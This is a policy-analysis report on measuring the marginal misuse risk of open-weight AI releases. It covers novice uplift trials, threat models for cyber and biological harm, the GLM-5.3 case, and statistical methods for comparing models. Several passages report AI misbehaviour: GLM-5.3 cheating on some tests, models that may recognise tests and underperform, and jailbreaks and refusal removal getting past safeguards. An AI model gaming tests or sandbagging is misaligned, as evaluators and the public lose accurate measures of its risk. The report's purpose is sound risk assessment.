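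On that measure, 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded and 5 of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was thus 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data fit a model that makes novices much worse and also one that more than doubles their success. The trial didn't show that AI has no effect, and how a document should report such a result is a matter for its treatment of uncertainty. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task:

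| Task | Web only | Web and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though cell culture comes close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 63% without, a significant difference. The researchers did not adjust for having tested several tasks, so this result deserves some caution. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps across the four main tasks. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42,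 with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems most likely.

Experts and experienced forecasters had expected much more, predicting that 27% of the AI arm and 12% of the control arm would complete the core tasks. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A non-AI baseline without video would have been too weak for this kind of work.

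### What the trial can't show about later models

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND published in November, gives a specific reason to expect that newer ones would help more. The team read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models, concentrating on the cloning task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, a problem they could solve at a computer.

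Much of the failure in the original trial's AI arm happened before manual skill mattered, and the models' bad advice contributed. Of the 60 people in that arm who requested materials, 56 asked for the right pieces but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that the difficulty was manual. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, and the notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people used the right pieces and a suitable method. The 12 successes are 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the 56. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful workers, so the others might not have done as well even with the right pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

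Nobody knows how much difference the better advice would make to novices in a laboratory, because the trial was not repeated. The trial was also unlike a real attack. Participants didn't have to buy equipment or materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. They also had no models tuned for biology, which a real attacker could use. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

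The trial's age is a serious problem when assessing open-weight models. CAISI's comparison placed GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025, which is several months newer than any model in the trial. A developer releasing a model that strong can cite Hong and colleagues for the success rate of novices without AI, but not as evidence that its own model gives novices little help.

### A newer trial of attack planning

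The largest of the newer studies, published in July 2026 by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested an Amazon model before release. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios. One group planned with a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design made it possible to separate help in writing a plan from help in improving one.

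The trial also used a definition of material uplift that was fixed in advance. The model had to raise a score by at least a tenth of the score's range, and the increase had to be statistically significant, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filter, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat test. A developer of open-weight models could run the same trial but could rely much less on these fixes once the weights were public.

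Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked. The Hong trial is stronger evidence of what would work, but it covers fewer kinds of attack.

A gain in success at a task also isn't an equal gain in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI multiplied success by five. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, but an assessment needs some estimate of this kind to relate uplift to harm.

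### Cheaper substitutes

Most release documents use a quicker method than a trial. A common one is to give the model a test that experts have also taken. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) uses the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on it, and Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29%.

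Comparing a model with experts is most informative when the model scores lower. A model with much less knowledge than an expert probably can't replace one, and until recently companies used such results to help rule out danger. But even a model that outscores experts might be of little use to a novice. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, yet it was among the models that made no significant difference to the core tasks in the Hong trial.

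Expert ratings of a model's advice have the same weakness. In the Amazon study, reviewers rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The ratings had no control arm, so they couldn't measure how much of the same information people were finding by themselves.

Assessors can also check whether people could find the model's answers by searching. They give a skilled searcher the same questions and a time limit, then count how many of the model's correct answers the searcher also finds. This is much cheaper than a trial, and it reveals when a model only repeats what is on the first page of results. But the outcome depends heavily on the searcher. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 5% with web search, while experts scored 22%. Someone who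 doesn't know the right terms may not find an answer that an expert can find in ten minutes, so the document should state who searched and for how long. Questions based on unpublished material, such as the troubleshooting test in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, avoid part of the problem because nobody can look up the answer directly.

It is still unclear how well any of these tests predicts laboratory success. In October 2026, the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announced a project to study this, which may produce better evidence.

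### Time, cost and irreversible releases

Developers can reasonably object that they can't run a trial for every model. One of the Hong study's researchers, writing for METR (2026), largely agrees. A team of four spent more than a year preparing and running the Hong trial, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies often have only days or weeks between the end of training and release.

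The author thinks money is the smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap, and several companies could share the bill. The author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests done on each model in between.

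Sharing a trial makes the most sense for the comparison with no AI. In the three-arm example, researchers would need about 250 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the 7-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 16,000 in each arm to detect the 1-point difference between the two models. A trial can realistically measure the 7-point difference, but researchers will usually have to measure the 1-point difference by testing the models directly.

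The METR proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, and it states that this assumption fails for releases that nobody can roll back, such as open-weight ones. A developer of open-weight models would therefore need the trial's result before release. It could offer the model through its own monitored service while the trial runs, then decide whether to release the weights. If the trial took as long as Active Site's, the delay would be at least two months, whereas Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

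A developer unwilling to wait that long could rely on the most recent shared trial, provided its model scores no higher than the trial's models on the relevant tests, with equal elicitation. If the new model is clearly stronger, the old result is no longer an upper bound on how much help it might give, and the developer should score its non-AI comparison as unmeasured.

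## Naming who could cause harm, and how

A novice who does 7 points better on a laboratory task with a model's help is more dangerous only if difficulty with that task was keeping them from causing harm. Test scores and uplift studies can't establish this by themselves, so a developer also needs a threat model.

### The parts of a threat model

A usable threat model starts with an actor, the actor's skill and money, and a target. The developer then lists the steps from obtaining the AI model to causing the harm, identifies the step that stops the actor today, and explains what the AI model changes at that step. Finally, the developer lists the existing defences the actor would still have to get past.

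The step that stops the actor matters most. Suppose that an attack has three steps, and that a certain kind of criminal succeeds at them 90%, 5% and 50% of the time. If the steps are independent and the criminal gets one try:

chance of success = 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.25%

A model that raises the second figure to 50% makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed, while one that raises the first from 90% to 99% only raises the overall chance of success to about 2.5%. The developer of either model could truthfully write that it helps criminals with one step of an attack. Kapoor and colleagues mention biological attacks as a possible real case, since access to information might not be a major barrier to them. If so, a model that answers more biology questions could add little risk.

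Different actors also get stuck at different steps, so a single estimate for "attackers" hides differences between them. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a July 2026 newsletter by mtslive, compares Anthropic's closed model Mythos with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Mythos is much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 in an amateur's hands, but its advantage is probably much smaller for a state with hundreds of hacking experts.

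Sometimes no single step is decisive. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no one task holds back most of the attackers in question, but that private AI agents could still transform their work by helping with many tasks at once. Modest gains at each step can compound into a large gain overall. An attacker who succeeds at each of five steps 60% of the time completes all five 7.8% of the time. If a model raises the success rate at each step to 75%, the attacker completes all five 23.7% of the time, about three times as often. For such threats, a developer should test whole attacks as well as separate skills.

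### One risk at three levels of detail

When a software maker publishes a security fix, the flaw becomes public, and criminals can use it to break into the networks of companies that haven't installed the fix. A hypothetical AI developer could describe this risk in several ways.

The vaguest assessments name only a domain, as in "The model could assist with cybersecurity misuse. We assessed this risk as low." A reader can't tell from this which cybersecurity test would be relevant or what score would count as high.

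A partial threat model might read: "Criminals could use the model to attack companies that have not installed security updates." The reader can then ask how many companies are late with their updates, and request tests on known flaws rather than undiscovered ones. But the sentence leaves out what currently stops these criminals, so the reader can't tell whether a high score on those tests would mean added risk.

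A full threat model fills in every part, and each part gives the reader something to check:

| Part | What the developer writes | Evidence a reader can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Small extortion groups | Police or insurers' estimates of how many exist |
| Skill and money | Ordinary IT skills, nobody who can write attack code, $10,000 to spend | Court records of past groups |
| Target | Mid-sized companies that take a month or more to install updates | Surveys of how long companies take |
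| Steps to harm | Obtain a working attack on a published flaw, enter the network, extort the company | Incident reports showing that real cases follow this course |
| Step that stops them now | Obtaining the attack before most companies have updated | What such groups pay for attacks today, and how long they wait |
| What the model changes | It builds the attack in a day for about $1,000 | Success rates with refusals removed, next to those of the best existing open-weight model |
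| Existing defences | Quick updates, network monitoring, filters on closed models | Tests against defended networks; how often closed services catch such requests |

The figures are invented, although $1,000 is roughly what Epoch AI reported for each attack that GLM-5.3 built from Mozilla's published fixes. The developer can publish all of this without describing how any attack works.

A reader can also prove the full version wrong, unlike the domain label. If these groups can already buy a working attack for $500, the model saves them no money at the step that supposedly stops them, and the developer should lower its estimate unless the model is also faster. If companies take three months to update rather than one, the estimate should go up.

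### Why Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite results

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated vulnerability detection but considerable for sexualised images made without consent. Open weights have the same general properties in both cases, so the difference comes from the actors, the obstacles they face and the available defences.

The people who search for software flaws range from lone hackers to state agencies. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But the more sophisticated attackers already had automated tools, so an open-weight model didn't remove their main obstacle. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software first, and they have better access to their own systems than outsiders do.

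The people who make non-consensual intimate images are mostly individuals or online groups, and they target people they know as well as public figures. Many were held back by a lack of skill, and a shared model tuned for this purpose removes that obstacle. The people depicted can't protect themselves the way software users can by installing a security update. Social media platforms can remove known images, an effort coordinated by the nonprofit Stop NCII, but people can also share them through anonymous or encrypted channels. By February 2024, open-weight models had been involved in several such incidents.

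Closed models also offer different levels of protection against the two harms. A closed image service can block requests for sexualised pictures of real people, and opening the weights removes that protection. A closed language model cannot block requests about software flaws as easily, because security staff make the same requests as criminals. Kapoor and colleagues therefore doubted that monitoring would reliably catch misuse, which means that opening the weights would remove less protection.

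That last judgement may be out of date. mtslive's newsletter argues that someone might trick a closed model into answering one forbidden question, but would find it much harder to hide a 32-step autonomous network attack. If that is right, closed services now offer more protection against long attacks than they did against single questions in 2024, so an open-weight release gives up more protection.

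The low estimate also doesn't cover all of cybersecurity. Kapoor and colleagues criticize researchers for often lumping different cyber threats together, and say that malware, for example, needs its own analysis. A developer who cites their result as evidence that "cyber risk" is low has misread it.

### Four kinds of actor, and what happens when they share

In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. The last column below, added for this report, gives the test that would best represent each tier.

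| Tier | What they can do | Test that represents them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model unmodified, with published jailbreaks (ways of getting round refusals) and other ready-made tools | The released model with known jailbreaks |
| Skilled developers | Edit or lightly fine-tune the model on one machine | A copy with refusals removed |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it | A copy tuned for the dangerous task, with tools |
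| Well-resourced actors | Do all this with private data and computing power comparable to a developer's | The same, with a much larger budget |

The risk from one tier can depend on what another tier does, so estimating each separately and adding up the results would be a mistake. A team that removes a model's safeguards can post the modified copy, and ordinary users who could never have removed them can then download it.

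Suppose 50 teams can make a modified copy and each has a 5% chance of sharing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An assessor should therefore usually assume that ordinary users will get a modified copy, even if nearly every team that can make one acts responsibly.

However, the framework also acknowledges that the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, the file is about 750 gigabytes, far too big for an ordinary home computer to run. Users can rent larger machines or look for one of the 37 compressed versions listed on the model's Hugging Face page, which also lists three fine-tuned ones. A threat model should specify which of these options a given actor could afford and consider whether the actor would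 know what to do with the model's output.

### From actors to a risk threshold

Tse and colleagues place these actors within a broader judgement that has four dimensions:

- *Deployment environment* covers where and under what oversight people run the model. For open weights this could be almost anywhere, with no monitoring.
- *Threat source* covers who or what could trigger the harm. It includes the four tiers of actor, but also human error and faults in the model itself.
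- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. The framework pays special attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, those that most directly decide whether the harm can happen. For open weights, it requires assessors to measure what a well-resourced actor could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

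A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what resilience can absorb. In the example of unpatched networks, the same model could be tolerable where companies install fixes within three days and intolerable where they take two months. The framework doesn't resolve the difficulty this creates. A developer that posts weights online releases them in both places at once, so it would need to consider the least prepared places as well as its own country.

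Open weights can also improve resilience, because defenders can run and adapt them too. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Hugging Face used an open model to analyse a hack by OpenAI agents in July because questions about the incident set off closed models' security filters. As Tse and colleagues say, whether such benefits lower the net risk depends on defenders adapting faster than attackers gain new capabilities.

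The framework recommends judging the dimensions together but gives no scale for weighing them, so two careful assessors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it crosses the threshold. To use the dimensions well, an assessor also needs a specific route to harm that somebody has already described. A developer could write a paragraph on each dimension and still leave out the target and the steps, so the list is better for checking a finished threat model than for replacing one.

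### GLM-5.3: what Z.ai published

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up later training. Z.ai reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3. The closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.0% and 76.5%. On another test, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, up from 39 for GLM-5.2.

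This comparison with both open and closed models is useful, and it improves on Z.ai's reporting for GLM-5.2, which CAISI noted included no cyber results. The results show that GLM-5.3 is more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at building attacks, but the card has no threat model. It doesn't name who might misuse the model or how, and it describes no safeguards.

The card's heading for this result, "Emergent Cyber Capability", is also an incomplete description. Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company may well have been surprised by how far the skill spread, especially to building attacks, but it had been training the model in a closely related skill.

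Z.ai explained more of its precautions outside the card. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company said in a post that selected launch partners would get access first and others later. It said it had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these precautions, only the refusal training comes with the weights.

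Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice. They say vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. Neither the framework nor the model card reports what those evaluations found. Z.ai also co-wrote the framework, so the account is partly its description of its own conduct. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, the other co-author organisation, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. That is a real change, though Wagner isn't a disinterested observer.

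*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. Z.ai's two-week delay would help only a little in the example above, where companies take a month or more to install updates. Partners might find flaws and software makers might fix them, but many companies would still be exposed when the weights came out. A developer with a full threat model could at least have compared the delay with the time defenders need.

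### Anthropic's report and the replies

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's September 29 assessment of GLM-5.3, found that the model could build complete attacks on software without human help, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview so that trusted defenders could use it first, and those defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accepted that defenders could benefit as well.

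The figures on safeguards matter most for ordinary users. A professional team could fine-tune the refusals away even if the simple techniques had failed every time, and could then share the result. The stronger part of the case for open weights is therefore what the model can do. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model produced 50 working attacks in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56, a gap small enough to be due to chance. CAISI had also found, twelve days before Anthropic's report, that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that a later evaluation by the security firm Irregular recorded some successful multistage attacks, but also that the model broke the rules of some tests. Assessors therefore need to check how it got each answer before treating a score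 as evidence of skill.

Z.ai does not appear to have replied publicly, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert did on October 6. As Blanco reports, Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after the weights came out, and argued that this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence that the model adds little risk. Attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no record with its developer, and victims may never learn which model the attackers used. A month is also a short time to plan, carry out and trace an attack.

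Both companies have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and in its report it tells potential customers that a free competitor is dangerous while its own products withstood the same tests. Z.ai promotes GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for coding, and a detailed account of how criminals might use it would not help sell it. *Media Monitor* describes the wider dispute as one between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run both open and closed models. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn noted Anthropic's financial motive but still thought its warning was right, and had published a similar one before Anthropic did. In jyn's view, the hard part now is getting the fixes installed, which is also the weak point in the example of unpatched networks.

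These interests are a reason to check the claims, though some are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests of its safeguards. Testing Claude's safeguards is harder because outsiders have to use Anthropic's service, where the company can close their accounts.

### Which domains to cover

A threat model for cyberattacks does not cover biological weapons or fraud, so a developer also has to decide which harms to analyse. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven that researchers had linked to open models: biological weapons, cyberattacks, voice-cloning scams, targeted phishing, disinformation, sexualised images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. Developers' rules for catastrophic risk tend to concentrate on biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the considerable marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues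 found was in images.

Records of real misuse can also help identify who could cause harm, and how. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including influence operations, surveillance, scams and biological misuse. A developer of open-weight models can't compile such a report from its own users' activity, because it doesn't see what they do with downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues suggest using evidence of abuse on comparable closed services instead. This is better than guessing, though it would probably miss some of the people who choose open weights to avoid being watched.

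A developer may reasonably leave out a domain if it gives a reason that a reader can check, but calling the domain "outside the scope of this assessment" doesn't give a reason. A developer can omit image abuse, for example, because its model produces only text. OpenAI left AI that speeds up AI research out of its gpt-oss study because the model was too far from the danger level, which is acceptable if the scores are available.

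Tse and colleagues leave out systemic risks and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Their reason is that no substantial evidence shows open release making these risks worse than closed release does, and they promise to add them if such evidence appears. A critic could refute this reason with one good study, which is a point in its favour. But it applies only when the alternative is closed release, so a developer whose alternative is to release nothing would need a different argument.

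GLM-5.3's model card reports no test of biological misuse and doesn't explain why. Readers can't tell from the card whether Z.ai ran such a test and found nothing alarming, or never ran one.

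## Reporting how uncertain the comparison is

Suppose a developer has chosen fair baselines, written a full threat model and found that its new model scores 4 points higher than the best existing open-weight model. The difference could reflect a real increase in what attackers can do, but it could also come from chance or from too little effort to tune the older model. Readers need to know how large each of these errors might be. The developer can calculate some of them and has to use judgement for the rest.

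### Where the errors come from

| Source of uncertainty | How it can mislead | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | A different set of similar tasks would have given different scores | Interval |
| Run-to-run variation | The same model can solve a task once and fail it the next time | Interval, from repeated runs |
| Incomplete elicitation | More tuning or better tools would have raised the scores | Judgement, with a record of the effort made |
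| Tests that only approximate harm | A model can pass a written test without helping anyone cause harm, or fail it and still help | Judgement |
| Models that recognise tests | A model may behave differently when it detects a test | Judgement |
| Improvements after release | Other people will tune the weights and build tools around them | Judgement, as a forecast |
| Doubt about the baseline | The comparison may leave out the strongest existing model | Results against several baselines, plus a judgement |

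Standard formulas exist only for sampling error and run-to-run variation, and these aren't always the largest errors. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, adding newer models to the comparison removed most of gpt-oss's lead in practical know-how. No interval published with GLM-5.2 would have covered the gains that Z.ai later got from the same base model.

A model that recognises that it is being tested might refuse more often or try less hard than it would for an attacker. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning and can make their tests more realistic, but neither method gives them a number to add to the score.

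It is easy to underestimate how much results vary between runs. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on the same business tasks and counted how often they did damage. One Mistral model did damage in 4 of 16 runs of one task, so an auditor who ran that task once would probably have missed the problem. On several other tasks the model did no damage in eight runs, but that result is still compatible with a damage rate of up to 37%. Likewise, if a model fails to build a working attack in eight attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 37%.

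### An interval for the difference

For two models tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is:

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference.

In a hypothetical example, a new model solves 62% of 100 tasks and an existing model solves 58% of another 100. The difference is 4 points, with a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 6.9 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +18 points, so the new model could be clearly weaker than the existing one or much stronger.

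The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but evaluators often write them in groups, such as ten tasks built around one software flaw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accounted for such grouping in a reading test with several questions per passage, and the standard error came out three times as large. Underestimates like this may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make correct intervals roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

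Repeating each task reduces run-to-run variation but not the variation due to the choice of tasks. In one of Miller's examples, going from one answer per question to four halves the total variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of the original variance.

A developer also has to decide what the interval describes. *New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Attackers choose their own targets, so a marginal-risk assessment usually needs the broader measure, which has wider intervals. NIST found that some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the broader measure.

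### "No significant difference" and "no material increase"

The interval from −10 to +18 includes zero, so the developer in the invented case can truthfully report no significant difference. But the data are also consistent with a rise of 18 points, and readers may wrongly take the report to mean that the release adds no material risk. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had the same limitation, since its interval also included a large benefit from AI.

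The attack-building results Blanco reported for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview have this problem too. GLM-5.3 was 1.5 points behind, and if each model made 410 attempts, the 95% interval for the difference is about −6 to +3 points. That doesn't show the models are equally good, and the interval should be wider if many attempts targeted the same flaw.

A developer that relies on "no significant difference" also benefits from testing less. With 20 tasks per model instead of 100, almost any difference would fail to reach significance. A *non-inferiority test* removes this advantage. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one, and a developer can use it to show that a new model isn't much more dangerous than existing ones. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the general method. Before running the test, the researcher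 chooses the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, and afterwards checks whether the whole interval is on the acceptable side of it.

The invented model fails with a margin of 5 points, because the upper limit for a one-sided 5% test (the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors) is about 15 points. The test was too small to rule out a rise of more than 5 points, but this doesn't prove that the model is more dangerous. The developer can still report that the data exclude a rise of more than about 15 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does the same for a different question, reporting the tightest margin its data support instead of only a pass or fail.

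Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning such tests. For two models with the same true success rate p and a margin m, each model needs:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

The value 1.645 means that a model whose true rise equals the margin has at most a 5% chance of being cleared, and 0.842 means that a model that adds nothing has an 80% chance. With p at 60% and a margin of 5 points, the test needs about 1,200 tasks per model. If the new model's true rise is 2 points, which the developer would consider acceptable, showing that the rise is below 5 points takes about 3,300 tasks per model.

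The margin should come from the threat model. If an attacker succeeds at the hardest step 5% of the time, a 5-point rise doubles the chance that the whole attack works. If the attacker already succeeds 60% of the time, the same rise increases that chance by only a twelfth. A developer that picks 5 points because it sounds small hasn't justified the margin. The developer also has to set the margin before seeing the results, or it could choose one that the model passes.

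### Testing both models on the same tasks

Few tests of dangerous skills have 1,200 tasks, but a developer can use fewer by giving both models the same ones. Some tasks are hard for every model and some are easy, and comparing the models task by task cancels out these differences in difficulty.

Suppose the two invented models had attempted the same 100 tasks. Both models solve the same 50 tasks, neither solves another 30, the new model alone solves 12, and the old model alone solves 8. The scores are still 62% and 58%, but the difference between them comes only from the 20 tasks that just one model solved. The standard error falls from 6.9 points to 4.5, and the 95% interval narrows to about −5 to +13 points.

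The table shows how many tasks a developer would need, for success rates near 60% and no true difference:

| Largest acceptable rise | Separate tasks, number per model | Same tasks, if the models disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 300 | about 120 |
| 5 points | about 1,200 | about 500 |
| 2 points | about 7,400 | about 3,100 |

How much a developer saves depends on how often the models disagree. Singh found a median disagreement rate of 12%, but he compared models with compressed copies of themselves. Two unrelated models would probably disagree more often. If their successes were independent, they would disagree on 48% of the tasks and the developer would save nothing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, in controlled experiments, comparing models on the same questions can reveal differences several times smaller. A developer should measure the disagreement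 rate in a small pilot before deciding how many tasks to run.

AISI's 70 short cyber tasks fall far short of this standard. If the two results being compared differ on 20% of tasks and success rates are near 60%, 70 shared tasks give an 80% chance of ruling out a rise only when the margin is at least about 13 points. ExploitGym's 869 tasks would be enough for a 5-point margin, provided the tasks are reasonably independent. If too few tasks exist, the developer has to accept a wider margin and explain why, or report the interval and say that it is inconclusive.

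### Why test results are usually a lower bound

A model that legitimately solves 62% of the tasks can do about that well under the test's conditions, and it might do better with more tuning, better tools or more attempts. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), says that describing elicitation is especially important for open models because people are likely to improve them considerably after release. A score can also be too high if the model saw the answers in training or cheated, so evaluators have to check for both before calling the score a lower bound on the model's ability.

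Tuning also involves luck, because two training runs with the same recipe can produce models with different scores. An attacker can train several copies and keep the best. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten copies will on average score 4 to 5 points above a typical one. Evaluators who tune a single copy therefore don't know how good an attacker's best copy would be. Developers of fine-tuned models almost never report this variation. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined 198 randomly sampled model cards and found that 73% included evaluation results but only three (1.5%) included results from more than one training run.

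The difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a lower bound. Even with equal elicitation, one model may improve more than the other with further tuning, which could widen the new model's 4-point lead or reverse it.

An assessment should describe the effort behind each score and estimate what more effort would achieve. A developer might write: "Four engineers tuned the model for three weeks, and its score rose from 49% to 62%. It was still rising by about 2 points a week when we stopped, so we expect a well-funded team to reach at least 66%." The forecast may be wrong, but readers can see the reason for it. If the score had levelled off after the first week, readers could be more confident that 62% was close to the limit for that method.

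The developer can also leave room for error in its decision. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek's December 2026 policy requires a recorded safety margin before the company releases the weights of a frontier model.

### What developers actually report

Published documents rarely contain enough information to check any of this. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. These reports were among the most detailed at the time. All three included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google DeepMind's gave labelled confidence intervals for it, and that report left out the human experts' scores, which the other two included. None fully described its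 elicitation. Some of the missing details, such as the number of questions in a test, would have taken almost no effort to add.

STREAM requires little here. To meet its minimum, a developer gives each score a labelled measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% interval. For full credit, it also reports the number of runs. A draft guide from CAISI also recommends intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov, and tells evaluators not to extend a benchmark result beyond its intended scope.

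Test conditions are even harder to find. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 50,000 published combinations of a model and a benchmark measure. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers reported none.

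Reuel and colleagues also found 181 cases in which several organisations reported the same measurement, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5%. The 5% cut-off does not account for sampling error, which could explain some of the gaps. But a developer that copies a rival's published score instead of retesting the rival's model could easily introduce an error as large as the difference it wants to measure.

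For open-weight models, a comparable result may not exist. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) looked for METR's time-horizon results, which estimate how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Costa found them for 26 of the 27 closed models in the sample and none of the 35 open-weight ones. Costa selected the sample for a particular analysis, so these proportions may not hold for all models.

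Singh's audit covers the claims most like those in a marginal-risk assessment. He examined 16 statements that a compressed model performs about as well as the original. None had a margin set in advance or task-by-task results for the tests it relied on, and five gave too little information for any numerical check. Singh also analysed 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals. In about 71% of them, the test could neither detect a difference nor show that the models were within 2 points of each other.

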